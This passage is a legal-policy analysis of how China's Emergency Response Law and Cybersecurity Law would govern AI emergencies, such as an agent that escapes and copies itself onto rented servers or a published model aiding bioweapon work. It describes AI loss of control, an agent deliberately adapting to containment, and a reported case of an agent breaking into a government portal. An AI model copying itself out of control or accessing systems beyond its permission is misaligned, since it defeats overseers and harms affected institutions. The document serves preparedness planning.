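The most serious objection to such a channel is that developers who had to report dangerous test results might run fewer tests. Legal protection would reduce that incentive but not remove it, because a report could still delay a profitable product. Developers would therefore need a duty to test as well as a duty to report, since they could otherwise comply by not testing.

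## Local command and incidents without a location

Under the Law, the government of the place where an incident happens usually takes charge, a rule that Chinese officials call *territorial management* (*shudi guanli*). The rule works well for a warehouse fire. But an AI agent running on servers in several provinces has no single location, so officials might have to decide which government was responsible before anyone could lead the response.

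### Why local governments go first

Article 16 of the Law makes emergency management "mainly" territorial. The 2007 Law already had this rule. Article 4 of the NPC Standing Committee's English text describes the system as "chiefly" one of territorial jurisdiction. Neither version states the reasons for the rule, but other provisions suggest them.

Local officials should know their area best. They keep the register of hazards under article 33, so they ought to know where chemicals are stored and who controls access to them. A county fire crew can also reach a fire before officials in Beijing can respond. The rule also makes it clear who is accountable. Section 5.6 of the 2025 Overall Plan holds local Party and government leaders responsible for the response, and article 95 of the Law allows the authorities to discipline local officials who handle an emergency late or badly.

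All of these reasons are weaker for an escaped AI agent. The government of a county with a large data centre probably doesn't know what the centre's customers are running. Distance also matters less, because an engineer in Beijing can cancel a stolen password as quickly as one in Hangzhou. And if the government of "the place" takes the blame, every government involved has a reason to argue that the incident happened somewhere else.

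Still, local command would have some value. In Case A, where an agent built by a Hangzhou company copies itself to rented servers, somebody would have to go to the company's office, wake the right engineers and secure the records. Hangzhou's officials could do that within an hour. Local responders may still lack important information, though. The port fire brigade in Tianjin didn't know what was stored across the road from its own station.

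### From the county to a national command

Under article 17, the county government acts first, before anyone has decided how serious the incident is. It must try to contain the situation, organise the rescue and report to the next level of government. If it can't control the harm, the government above it must take charge. Section 3.3.3 of the 2025 Overall Plan adds rules based on the first estimate of severity and on where the incident spreads.

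| Situation | Who commands |
|---|---|
| Ordinary incident | The county |
| Relatively major incident | The city |
| Major or especially major incident | In principle, the province where it happens |
| Incident that crosses administrative borders | The affected areas jointly, or the next government above all of them |
| Incident beyond local capacity | The next level up gives support or takes command |
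| "When necessary" | A national command body |

Even an especially major incident therefore stays under provincial command in principle. This seems to conflict with article 19, under which the State Council, led by the premier, decides how to handle such incidents. The two rules are compatible if the central leadership makes the main decisions and the province carries them out. For example, Beijing might decide to close certain data centres, and the province would send people to do it.

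The central leadership can also take over the operation. Under section 2.1 of the plan, a designated senior leader heads a national command body that includes officials from the Party, the State Council, the military and the affected provinces. This can be an existing body or a new one approved by the Central Committee and the State Council. It coordinates regions and departments and decides on requests from local governments, but refers important ones to the central leadership. The plan does not specify when such a body is needed.

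The 2024 revision clarified the make-up of command bodies, according to China Daily. In Wei's text, a local command includes the head of the government, officials from the relevant departments, and officers from the fire service, the army and the armed police. The final text adds "and others", which should leave room for an AI specialist. Section 2.3 of the plan separately allows any command body to appoint a group of expert advisers.

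Another rule in section 3.3.3 assumes a physical scene. All personnel, equipment and supplies that enter the site come under the on-site command, which keeps rescue teams from getting in one another's way. The people responding to an escaped AI agent might work from different cities and never enter any site, so this rule would do little to coordinate them.

### Where Case A happened

Suppose that none of the three provinces where the agent rented servers is Zhejiang, Hangzhou's province. The Law does not define the place of an incident, so at least four answers are possible:

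- **The developer's district in Hangzhou.** The company is there, along with the engineers and most of the evidence.
- **The place the agent escaped from.** The company might have been running it in a data centre in another province.
- **The counties where the copies are running.** Officials there could have the machines switched off.
- **The places where people suffer harm.** Users could be anywhere in the country, and so far nobody has been harmed.

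The reporting rules support the first answer. A company reports to its own local government and, under the cybersecurity measures, to "the local provincial cyberspace agency" (China Law Library's translation). For a Hangzhou company, that would presumably be Zhejiang's agency. Zhejiang would then hear of the incident first and could begin work at the company.

But Zhejiang has no authority over a data centre in another province. Each county with a copy could treat it as an incident in its own area under article 17 and have it shut down, and the article does not prevent several counties from acting at once. This would be quick, but without coordination, the first county to shut down its copy might destroy the logs that investigators needed to find the others. A capable agent might also notice that its copies were disappearing and move the rest.

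Article 18 covers incidents that cross administrative boundaries. It assigns responsibility either to the next government above all the affected areas or jointly to the governments directly above each area. Who is responsible in Case A depends on what counts as an affected area. If the areas are provinces, both options lead to the State Council, because it is directly above every province. If they are a Hangzhou district and three counties elsewhere, the second option could leave four city governments in joint charge. While the agent was spreading, those cities would have to set up the information-sharing system that Article 18 requires.

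The State Council is the better choice. Article 18 can bring it in because of geography alone, even if Case A has caused no deaths or losses and has a low severity grade. But the article does not specify who chooses between the two options or how quickly.

The plan also calls for neighbouring areas to prepare together for incidents that affect a region or a river basin, but an AI agent looking for cheap servers would have no reason to choose neighbouring provinces.

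The time needed to settle command would depend mostly on who noticed the copies first. If the company discovered the escape and promptly reported it with a list of the servers, the central leadership could put somebody in charge the same day. If the server firms noticed first, it could take days or weeks, because article 18 helps only after somebody connects their separate reports. These are estimates, since no Chinese authority has handled such an event.

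In Case B, where the model has been published, nobody knows where all the copies are or where an attack would happen. The developer's home is the only fixed location, so the local government there would probably have to act first.

### When a central department takes charge

The last paragraph of article 17 of the Law contains an exception to local command. If a law or administrative regulation makes a department of the State Council responsible for an emergency, that rule applies, and local governments must cooperate and give support. An AI emergency would fit this exception well if such a rule existed.

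The 2025 Overall Plan assigns cyber incidents to the Party's central cyberspace office, which makes it the most obvious candidate for the exception. But the plan is neither a law nor an administrative regulation, a formal type of rule that the State Council issues. Wei's comparison suggests that this matters, because the 2021 draft also accepted "relevant provisions" of the State Council as a basis for the exception, which might have covered an emergency plan. The December 2023 draft omitted those words, as does the final text.

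The plan also describes the office's role in fairly weak terms, using "coordinate the handling" of these incidents where it uses "organise and command" for the province. Central departments also act as coordinators for the national command bodies in their fields. So the cyberspace office would probably run the day-to-day work of a national command for Case A, but the assignment alone does not take command away from Zhejiang.

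The Cybersecurity Law does not clearly trigger the exception either. In CSET's translation of the version amended in October 2025, article 55 requires the national cyberspace authorities to coordinate with other departments on emergency mechanisms, plans and drills, which is mostly work done before an incident. Under article 59, any emergency that results from a cybersecurity incident is handled under the Emergency Response Law, where article 17 would again put the county in charge.

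Article 17 calls for a rule that makes a department responsible for the response. Article 55 does not go that far, although coordinating the emergency mechanism could be read as implying responsibility for using it. The State Council could remove the doubt by issuing an administrative regulation on AI emergencies, without waiting for the legislature.

Other central bodies could claim a role. The cyberspace office has the best claim to Case A, because its officials already treat loss of control as part of their field. TC260's latest framework, written under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, also warns that agents pursuing legitimate goals might launch attacks on their own and cause large-scale cybersecurity incidents without warning. But the police supervise AI companies too. According to National Business Daily's *生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026), the Ministry of Public Security's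 cyber bureau had local police inspect registered AI models and services during 2026. The inspectors found that most operators focused on reducing wrong outputs and had no verifiable control over how people used the output. They also reminded companies that registration does not prove safety.

The industry ministry has a narrower claim to lead. Its emergency plan for data security incidents puts the ministry's own leading group in charge of such incidents in industry and information technology, under a national coordination mechanism. If officials treated the agent's weights as stolen data, this plan might also apply. The three authorities could cooperate, and in a serious case the central leadership would make them. The danger is that each might reasonably wait for another to lead during the first few hours.

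Responsibility can also fall on whoever runs a system. This is one of the principles in a trial plan from Cangxi, a county in Sichuan, which covers only cybersecurity incidents within the county. The principle is sensible for a hospital's computers but harder to apply to an escaped copy of the agent, because the server firm runs the machine and the Hangzhou company built the software, and neither chose to run the agent there.

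### WannaCry and central command

China has already dealt with a network emergency that had no single location. On 12 May 2017, a malicious program called WannaCry began spreading between computers, locking files and demanding 300 dollars in bitcoin to release them. It reached about 150 countries. In China it hit universities and government departments, and Xinhua (2017) reported that it paralysed online payment systems at petrol stations across the country.

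CNCERT, the national response team, could see the whole outbreak, which no county could have done. Yan Hanbing, a deputy head of its operations department, said in state television's *让互联网装上“安全网”* (2017) that CNCERT had detected more than a million attacks and almost 10,000 infected machines by midday on 13 May, and that it put the number of infected machines at about 35,000 on 14 May. When an outbreak grows that fast, provinces have little time to discuss who should lead.

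About six weeks after the WannaCry outbreak began, the authorities published a national plan for cybersecurity incidents. Xinhua reports that a serious incident triggers an emergency headquarters, round-the-clock monitoring and coordination among departments under the plan. The outbreak was probably not the only reason for the plan, because the Cybersecurity Law adopted the year before already required an emergency mechanism.

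In November the industry ministry added a plan for public networks. According to *MIIT publishes the emergency response plan for cybersecurity incidents*, a summary by the law firm CMS, an office under the Cyberspace Administration and the ministry coordinates the sectoral and local authorities. Under this plan, central coordination does not require first assigning an incident to a county.

Provinces have their own emergency plans. Under the Shanghai Municipality's plan (2019), leaders of the city's cyberspace commission choose the commander, and the headquarters goes wherever the response needs it. This would suit the response to an escaped AI agent better than a rule that puts the headquarters at the scene.

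These plans offer a ready-made command for Case A, if officials accept it as a cybersecurity incident. But WannaCry was easier to handle in one important way, because a red screen showed victims that their computers were infected. They wanted to get rid of it and could start on their own machines without waiting for orders. In Case A, a server firm might see only a customer who paid on time. Central command would have to find the copies and persuade the firms that they had a problem.

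### Incidents that start or spread abroad

Article 104 covers emergencies outside China that kill or injure Chinese citizens or damage the property of Chinese people or organisations, or that may do so. The Foreign Ministry leads the response, together with other central departments and the relevant local governments. The article suits emergencies such as an earthquake that traps Chinese tourists, where the main tasks are to contact the foreign government and bring people home.

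Article 104 could also apply to the foreign copies in Case A if they threatened, for example, a Chinese bank. The Foreign Ministry would then lead the response to the copies abroad, while the State Council or the cyberspace office handled those at home. Diplomats would be useful for asking another government to shut down a server, but splitting the lead would be awkward because copies of one agent could work together across the border. If the foreign copies threatened only foreigners, article 104 would not apply.

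Article 14's general sentence on international cooperation covers all phases of emergency work but contains no duty to warn another country, no deadline and no contact point. The 2017 cybersecurity plan is a little more specific. According to Reuters (2017), it requires the relevant departments to open international channels of communication when an international threat suddenly appears. TC260's framework calls for cooperation through bodies such as the World AI Cooperation Organization, but mainly on strategy, rules and standards.

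A recent Australian case shows how slowly such news can travel, even between a company and a friendly government. In June 2026 an AI agent at the American company OpenAI broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

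OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards on its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI later said the agent had found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without needing an account or password.

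The company's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. It did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They began to verify it after the weekend and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent and three months after the breach happened.

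The Australian government disclosed the breach later that month. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese also raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. It also reports that three other government systems might have been compromised. The known harm was small. Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*).

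News of the breach took roughly 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI did not contact anyone in the Australian government for the first 83 of those days, although it had known about the breach for at least 29 of them. Better command arrangements in Canberra could therefore have saved at most nine days. The server's location was clear all along, but the government responsible for that location did not know about the breach.

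The same could happen in China. If a foreign company's agent broke into a portal in Hangzhou, then under territorial management the local district would be in charge of an incident it did not know about. China's reporting duties would not help much, because they fall mainly on organisations in China, and the foreign company would hold the evidence.

The reverse case, in which a Hangzhou company's agent breaks into a foreign government's portal, is harder for Chinese law. The company might not have to report the break-in under the cybersecurity measures, which require a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. A lawyer could argue that "the country" means China. Article 60 of the Law might still require a report to Chinese officials, since an agent breaking into computers is abnormal. But neither the Law nor the 2025 Overall Plan expressly requires those officials to tell the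 victim.

A foreign government that found copies of the Case A agent on its own servers would also need to know whom to call in China. It could try the Foreign Ministry, the cyberspace office, CNCERT or the police, but a warning sent to the wrong one might sit in an inbox, as OpenAI's did. China could reduce that risk now by giving other governments the phone number of an office with AI specialists on duty day and night.

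## What authorities may order during an emergency

Whoever leads the response to an AI emergency will need powers over the machines, the companies that run them and perhaps the networks between them. The Law contains two lists of emergency powers, and which one applies depends on the category of the incident. Neither list mentions software, so we can only infer from the text how the powers might apply to an AI emergency. They fit Case A, in which an agent copies itself across rented servers, fairly well, but few of them fit Case B, in which a published model helps novices work towards a biological weapon.

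### The two lists

Article 73 covers natural disasters, accidents and public health incidents. Wei's text lists eleven items, and the government in command must use at least one. It can control sources of danger, seal off dangerous sites, restrict or ban the use of equipment, close premises, and suspend production or business that could make the harm worse. The items that grant these powers also allow "other" control or protective measures, which leaves room for steps the drafters did not foresee.

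Under article 74, which covers public security incidents, officials can separate people who are fighting, check identity papers, and put extra guards on government offices and embassies. They can also control buildings, vehicles, equipment and the supply of fuel, gas, electricity and water in a particular area. They can take other measures only if a law, an administrative regulation or the State Council provides for them. Officials would therefore have more freedom in Case A if they classed it as an accident, although only article 74 lets them control the electricity supply.

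Both lists apply only after an incident has happened. Before that, during a red or orange alert, article 67 lets a government close places that the expected incident might harm. This power would be better suited to closing a hospital that the agent seemed likely to attack than the data centre running the agent. The article also provides for keeping electricity and communications running, so it is a poor basis for cutting either. But its last item allows other preventive measures set out in laws, regulations or rules. Ministries can issue rules, so the Cyberspace Administration could presumably write one for AI that allowed officials to pause downloads of a model during an alert.

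The powers in both lists belong to governments. If the Party's central cyberspace office coordinated the response to Case A, it would need a government, or a command body that a government had set up, to issue the orders. Under article 20, orders from such a body have the same force as the government's own.

The cyberspace authorities also have powers under the Cybersecurity Law. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) translates the version in force since 1 January 2026. The table shows the closest provision for each action an AI emergency might require.

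| Action | Closest provision | What it requires first |
|---|---|---|
| Cut power to a data centre | Article 74, or article 73 by closing the site | An incident in the right category |
| Make a cloud provider stop a customer's programs | Article 73; Cybersecurity Law, article 57 | An incident |
| Suspend a model's public service | Article 73 | An incident |
| Borrow computing capacity | Articles 12 and 76 | An urgent need in responding to an emergency |
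| Call in experts | Article 73 | An incident |
| Demand information | Article 83 | A need for it in emergency work |
| Restrict network communications | Cybersecurity Law, article 60 | State Council approval |
| Withdraw published weights | Cybersecurity Law, articles 50 and 52 | Prohibited content or a malicious program |

### Cutting power to a data centre

If officials treat Case A as an accident, the Law does not expressly allow them to cut off the electricity. Article 73 mentions the power supply only as something to repair. However, the government could close the data centre or ban the use of its servers, and the operator would then have to switch them off. If the operator refused, officials could argue that disconnecting the building was one of the "other control measures" in Article 73.

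Article 74 would remove that doubt, but someone would first have to class Case A as a public security incident. The article also refers to the supply in a particular area, which fits a siege better than a case involving a rented server. Cutting off a district to stop one customer's programs could also cut off homes and clinics.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* lists power, data centres, networks, factories and robots as the five kinds of infrastructure that an escaped AI would need to operate at global scale. It reserves the shutdown of power systems for its most severe class of incident, in which governments accept catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse. An agent that has hurt nobody is far less serious than that. Closing one data centre is probably the most that officials could justify in the first hours of Case A, and they would need a reason why a narrower order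 would not work.

Officials may also be accustomed to stricter rules on disconnection. After several gas explosions in late 2021 and early 2022, the city government of Puyang, in Henan, let gas companies cut off customers who tampered with their equipment and refused to fix it. Changhao Wei reports that the city's legislature found this unlawful because the government had skipped conditions in higher-level rules, including written notice and an assessment that the violation might cause an accident. Articles 73 and 74 contain no such conditions, so an emergency order could be much quicker.

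### Stopping a customer's programs

An order to stop only the agent's programs would cause far less disruption. A government could issue it under article 73, either to control a source of danger or to suspend business that could make the harm worse. Article 78 requires organisations in the place where an incident happens to obey such orders. A server firm in another province might object that the incident happened in Hangzhou, but that objection is weak if a copy of the agent is running on the firm's own machines.

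Article 57 of the Cybersecurity Law is probably a better basis. When a cybersecurity incident occurs, it calls for the authorities to require network operators to take technical and other measures to remove hidden dangers and stop the harm from spreading. "Network operators" include companies that provide services over a network, so a cloud provider with servers in mainland China should qualify. But the article does not specify who issues the demand, so two agencies might give the same company conflicting instructions.

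Article 58 can apply earlier, before any incident has occurred. If a network poses fairly significant security risks, provincial authorities may summon the head of the company that operates it, and the company must then fix the problem. This would be useful if a provider had noticed odd accounts but nobody had yet confirmed an escape, though summoning an executive is a slow way to stop a program.

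Any such order depends on the provider being able to tell which programs belong to the agent. If it can't, it must either risk leaving some of them running or stop the work of innocent customers. The State Council could issue a wider order to the whole industry under article 75 of the Law, but only if the emergency was seriously disrupting the national economy, and Case A does not do so at the start.

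A provider might also act before anyone orders it to, but it would then risk a claim from a customer whose programs it had stopped by mistake. Article 101, which legislators added only in the final text, refers to the rules on necessity in the Civil Code and the Criminal Law. These can excuse someone who acts to protect people or property from a danger already under way. A provider could rely on them if a copy was breaking into a bank, but relying on them would be riskier if the copy was merely running.

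### Suspending a model's service

Article 73 also seems to allow a government to suspend a public AI service, because the service is a business activity. In Case A, this depends only on whether keeping the service open could make the harm worse. It could if the service used the same agent and the company did not know why the first copy had escaped.

Zhang and colleagues recommend suspending internal as well as public access to a critically dangerous model. Article 73 appears to cover both, since it lets officials restrict the use of equipment no matter who uses it.

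A developer could usually suspend its service faster than a government could draft an order. In February 2024, for example, Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people after a problem with the content. In China, the state-backed AI Industry Alliance told organisations using the OpenClaw agent to shut down risks as soon as they found them. That was only guidance, and a company whose main product was at stake might prefer to wait for an order.

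### Restricting the network

Article 60 of the Cybersecurity Law allows temporary restrictions on network communications in specified regions if the State Council decides on or approves them. In CSET's translation, the purpose can be to protect national security and public order or to deal with a major "societal security" incident, which is another English rendering of the Emergency Response Law's fourth category. If officials had classed Case A as an accident, they would have to justify restrictions on grounds of national security and public order.

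The provision suits a riot, in which the people involved are in one place and organise by phone. Restricting communications across the three provinces in Case A would cut off tens of millions of people, probably including the engineers trying to find the agent. A copy of the agent that lost its connection could keep running on its own server, and copies outside those provinces would be unaffected.

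A narrower restriction seems more useful. Under article 57, officials could require operators to block connections to particular servers, perhaps without consulting the State Council. But the law does not define where a technical measure under article 57 ends and a restriction on communications under article 60 begins. Blocking ten addresses presumably falls under article 57, while shutting down a province's internet falls under article 60. An official who needed to block every connection to a large foreign cloud company would have reason to consult the State Council.

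### Borrowing computing capacity, experts and information

Investigators might need a lot of computing capacity to search records and test the escaped model. Articles 12 and 76 let governments and their departments requisition equipment, which plainly includes servers, as well as facilities and premises, from organisations and individuals. The authorities must pay fair and reasonable compensation.

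It is less clear whether officials could requisition an hour of cloud computing, because it is a service. Article 76 lets them require providers of public services, such as medical care and transport, to supply those services. The list is not exhaustive, and a large cloud platform that hosts hospital and bank systems might count. It would be simpler to take over a group of servers for a week and compensate the customers who had been using them, although article 12 expressly promises compensation only for requisitioned property.

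The Law lets officials call in people as well as machines. Article 73 keeps a power from the 2007 Law to require people "with given specialties to provide services" (English text in China Daily, 2019). A government could use it to bring in engineers from a rival company. Article 90 requires employers to keep paying anyone called in, and article 105 requires foreigners working in China to obey emergency orders too. Article 74, which covers public security incidents, has no equivalent power, so a government dealing with one would have to rely on volunteers or on citizens' general duty under article 23 to take part in emergency work.

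The company's own staff would know the most about the agent, but they might also be responsible for its escape. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting companies call on outside experts vetted in advance. That seems better than searching for experts on the first night, when officials would have little time to check their competence or conflicts of interest.

Article 83 lets governments and their departments demand information they need for an emergency response. Those asked must provide it unless another law makes an exception. In Case A, the company would have to hand over test results and a list of the agent's accounts, and server firms would have to hand over records. Those records should exist, because article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law requires operators to keep network logs for at least six months.

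It is uncertain whether article 83 would apply to Case B. The article refers to the needs of emergency work, which includes prevention, but also to information needed for "response and rescue", which suggests that something must already have happened. A health official who wanted the developer's test results could reasonably argue that the article covers prevention too.

The government must keep the information it receives strictly confidential. The Law has no penalty for breaking this duty, which Changhao Wei finds curious. In most emergencies a leak would be a privacy problem, but in Case B the test results might describe how the model helped with a weapon, and leaking them could do as much damage as the model itself.

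### Withdrawing published weights

No provision clearly covers the withdrawal of a published model. Article 73 might have been enough, since taking down a file is one way to control a source of danger, but it applies only after an incident, and none has happened in Case B. The best provision in the Law is article 33, which lets officials order precautions at a source of danger.

Under article 50 of the Cybersecurity Law, a company that runs a download service must stop serving users who it knows have supplied malicious programs or prohibited information, and must delete the material. Under article 52, the authorities can require operators to stop transmitting prohibited information, and can have it blocked if it comes from abroad. Companies that refuse face fines of up to 2 million yuan, or 10 million if the consequences are exceptionally severe. The higher limit is ten times the maximum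 fine under the Emergency Response Law. The authorities can also close the companies' websites.

These articles would apply only if a file of model weights counted as prohibited information or a malicious program. It is unlikely to count as a malicious program, because the model does what its users ask. Officials could argue that it is prohibited information under article 48, which bans publishing information about the production of prohibited items, because a file that reliably produces instructions for a biological weapon contains those instructions in another form. A hosting platform could answer that the file contains only numbers, and that the same reasoning would make a chemistry student's memory prohibited information. The officials' argument seems good enough for an emergency, but a rule that explicitly covered model weights would be much safer.

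Article 24 might also help. It requires a provider that discovers a security defect, vulnerability or "other risks" in its network product to immediately take remedial measures, inform users and report the matter. If published weights are a network product, the developer would have to warn people who had downloaded them and report the danger, in addition to its reporting duty under article 60 of the Emergency Response Law. The developer could object that article 24 concerns security flaws and that its product works properly.

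At best, these powers would stop new downloads from Chinese sites, which is worth doing because fewer people would obtain the model.

### Proportionality and remedies

Article 10 limits every power in the Law. Measures must fit the nature, degree and extent of the harm an incident may cause. If several measures would work, officials must choose the one that best protects people's rights and does less damage to third parties and the environment. In Case A, officials would normally have to stop the agent's programs before closing a data centre, and close a data centre before restricting a province's network.

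This test is harder to apply to a small chance of enormous harm, because article 10 does not explain how to weigh probability against severity. Officials could justify almost any measure or almost none, depending on whether they thought the agent might cause a catastrophe or was only a nuisance. Starting with the mildest measure can also be risky. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* distinguishes accidental loss of control, for which it recommends automatic circuit-breakers that are easy to reset, from cases where an AI deliberately undermines human control and adapts to the response. In those cases, each mild measure that failed could give the agent time to prepare for the next one.

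The requirement to adjust measures promptly is a partial answer. A government could stop a wide group of servers for a few hours, then restart those that investigators had cleared. This would harm some innocent customers, but only briefly, and article 10 seems to allow it if no narrower measure would work.

Ending the measures raises a similar problem. Under article 86, the government must lift the response and stop its emergency measures once it has controlled *or* eliminated the threat. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* warns that responders who relax containment before eliminating the threat will have to start again, since dormant copies may remain. Officials could rely on another part of article 86, which lets them continue measures needed to prevent secondary incidents. But a closed data centre loses money every day, and its owner could fairly argue that an agent with no known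 running copies was under control.

The remedies for excessive measures are weak. Article 12 guarantees compensation for property that the authorities requisition, but the Law does not guarantee it for businesses that they close. Article 89 requires local governments to plan relief and compensation based on the losses and the measures they took, so a closed business can ask for compensation but has no fixed entitlement to it. Officials can face discipline for unlawful measures that infringe people's rights to life and health. The December 2023 draft covered more personal rights, but neither version mentioned property. A company could still sue or seek state compensation, but its case could be delayed, because article 13 provides for pausing time limits and proceedings that emergency measures disrupt.

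Emergency orders are subject to some political supervision. Article 25 requires governments to file them promptly with the standing committee of the local people's congress and to report to it afterwards. The Puyang case suggests that such bodies sometimes object, though that dispute concerned an ordinary rule, not an emergency order.

After COVID-19, Changhao Wei doubted whether officials would respect proportionality. The border quarantine law, revised at the same session as the Emergency Response Law, gives that doubt some support. Legislators deleted an article that would have let central departments restrict travel to particular countries and stop issuing travel documents, but they kept a power for the State Council to order "other necessary" measures in a major outbreak. Wei thinks they probably did not mean to take away the powers in the deleted article.

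In an AI emergency, weak remedies may make officials more willing to close a data centre, because they have less reason to fear a lawsuit, but they may also discourage companies from reporting problems. A cloud provider that expected to lose a week's income without compensation would have a reason not to report a customer's strange activity on its servers. Guaranteeing payment for closures ordered in good faith would probably cost the state little and make early reports more likely.

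### Copies beyond the reach of an order

The Cybersecurity Law applies to networks within mainland China. CSET's translator notes that the Chinese term excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, so an agent could move outside the law's normal scope by renting a server in Hong Kong.

Article 77 does extend to people and organisations outside the mainland whose activities endanger China's cybersecurity. If the consequences are severe, the police ministry and other departments can freeze their assets or impose other sanctions. CMS says that the 2025 amendment extended liability to any such activity, not only attacks on critical infrastructure, and that the authorities had not clarified which activities count. The threat of sanctions might put pressure on a foreign company that knowingly kept the agent running, but it would do little about one that did not know. Freezing a company's assets also would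 not shut down its servers, so Chinese officials would have to ask the company or its government for help.

Article 79 requires individuals in the place where an incident happens to obey lawful orders, and in Case B officials could publicly order everyone in China to delete the model from their private machines. Most people would probably comply, but someone who meant to build a weapon would not, and officials would have no practical way to check every home computer.

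### RAND's list of response needs

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research institute RAND, groups what governments and developers need under detection, escalation and containment. The powers in China's two lists mainly serve containment. On escalation, the report finds no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and Chinese law also lacks them.

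They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. That is a serious problem for a system whose strongest powers begin only after an incident. Article 58 of the Cybersecurity Law helps a little because officials can use it on the basis of risk alone. Tracking computing resources, as RAND recommends, would help more. Officials could use Article 83 to get that information during an emergency, but routine tracking would need a separate rule.

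RAND's account also describes open models as a difficulty and recommends stronger protection for model weights. This would help prevent a leak or an unwise release but, like the Chinese powers, could not undo one.

The largest difference concerns methods. Somani and colleagues say ordinary cybersecurity tools, such as firewalls and malware detection, are essential but may not be enough, and they call for more research on containment. They want developers to prepare rapid, flexible measures and practise their escalation procedures. Chinese law requires less. Article 27 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to write emergency plans and deal with risks such as viruses and intrusions, but it does not expressly require a developer to have a tested way of stopping its own agent. Hangzhou could order the company in Case A to stop every copy within an hour, but the company might not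 know how to do it.

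## Informing the public and controlling rumours

If the company in Case A could not stop its agent, officials in Hangzhou would soon have to explain that to the public. The Law requires governments to publish information about emergencies promptly and bans everyone from inventing or deliberately spreading falsehoods about them. But when an AI agent copies itself across rented servers, the company has most of the early facts, so officials might struggle to tell an accurate warning from a rumour.

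### What the government must publish

Article 7 requires the responsible governments and departments to promptly publish information about an emergency, along with their decisions, orders and measures. If they find false or incomplete information that may affect social stability, they must promptly publish accurate information to correct it. The article bans false information but not incomplete information, a category that would include almost any early report.

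The article sets no deadline. The 2025 Overall Plan determines who speaks, and its section 3.3.5 sets the order in which information is released. Local authorities first release a brief notice, then their preliminary findings and the measures they have taken, and then updates. The first press conference should normally take place within 24 hours. This provision comes after the rules on major incidents, so it probably doesn't require a press conference for every small fire.

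| Situation | Who publishes |
|---|---|
| Warning before an incident | A government at county level or above, or a body it authorises |
| Most incidents | The local Party committee, government and their departments |
| Major or especially major incident with heavy casualties or a large social impact | The province, or the central department leading the response |
| National response | The national command body, or the Party's Central Propaganda Department with the lead department |

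Case A could have a low severity grade because nobody has died, so a Hangzhou district government might have to inform the public about an event in three provinces. A national response would solve this, but only after the central leadership decided to launch one.

A deadline can make officials speak early without ensuring that what they say is accurate. Tianjin's environmental chief reassured the public about pollution 17 hours after the explosions there, well within the present limit. The penalties for silence are also weak. Article 95 allows discipline for officials who publish false information or fail to issue an alert on time, if harm follows. None of its nine grounds clearly covers an official who tells the public nothing once an incident has begun.

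The duty under article 83 to keep companies' information confidential could also hinder disclosure to the public. The company in Case A could argue that article 83 covers its test results, while officials could answer that article 7 requires them to inform the public. The Law does not specify which duty prevails.

### What the press may report

An early draft of the Law, from 2006, would have let local governments fine news organisations 50,000 to 100,000 yuan for breaking the rules when reporting on an emergency, or for reporting falsely. *Law 'will ensure accurate info'* (Sun, 2006) quotes an official who said the provision would make the media more accountable without harming regular reporting. Newspapers disagreed, and legislators dropped the fines in June 2007.

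China Media Project's *Chinese media respond to revised draft of emergency response law* (2007) translates some of the editorials. The Beijing News recalled fears that local governments would use the vague phrase "in violation of regulations" to stop normal reporting. Southern Metropolis Daily conceded that unified action could make a response more efficient, but argued that competition for information gets closer to the truth. It also welcomed the removal of a clause telling governments to "manage" news reports about disasters.

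Similar wording remains in article 66, which applies during a warning period. After an alert of any colour, the local government must regularly publish forecasts and assessments that concern the public, and it must "manage" the reporting of that information. The Law does not define "manage", which could mean giving every newspaper the latest forecast or telling editors what to leave out. An alert about Case A would therefore bring the public more official information but also give officials more control over the coverage, so a reporter investigating the company might have less freedom than before the alert.

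Article 8 is more favourable to journalists. Wei's comparison shows that the 2021 draft called on the media to expose breaches of emergency law but did not require governments to help. The final text requires governments to support both news coverage and "supervision by public opinion", the Chinese term for watchdog journalism. Governments must also "guide" the media, and reports must be timely, accurate, objective and fair.

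Changhao Wei notes that the article calls for a system of press interviews and coverage without giving specifics. That vagueness caused concern while the bill was still a draft. Dang's *China's emergency law amendment may curb media reporting on disasters and accidents* reported that media analysts thought the bill could limit coverage, depending on how the government enforced it. One former academic wanted it to guarantee the media's right to interview people and publish. The South China Morning Post editorial *China law must allow legitimate reporting* described experts' fears that reporters could lose access to disaster sites and sources. The final text does not guarantee the right to interview and publish, and it sets no specific penalty for officials who turn reporters away.

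Access to sources would matter most in an AI emergency. Reporters would learn very little from standing outside a data centre, so they would depend on engineers, who might risk their jobs by talking.

### Penalties for false information

Article 97 punishes people who invent and spread false information about an emergency, or who spread it knowing that it is false. The authorities can issue a warning and order a correction. If the consequences are serious, they can also suspend the offender's business or revoke its licences. Public employees who commit the offence also face discipline.

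Article 102 leaves heavier penalties to other laws. Until the end of 2025, the public order law let police detain someone for five to ten days for disturbing public order by spreading rumours or falsely reporting a danger or an epidemic. Police could also add a fine of up to 500 yuan. In minor cases, the penalty was either a shorter detention or a fine. Police can impose these penalties without a trial, according to the Library of Congress' *FALQs* (2020). A revised version of the law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers new kinds of disruptive conduct, according to Xinhua's *China revises public security administrative penalty law* (2025). Its penalties still include warnings, fines and detention.

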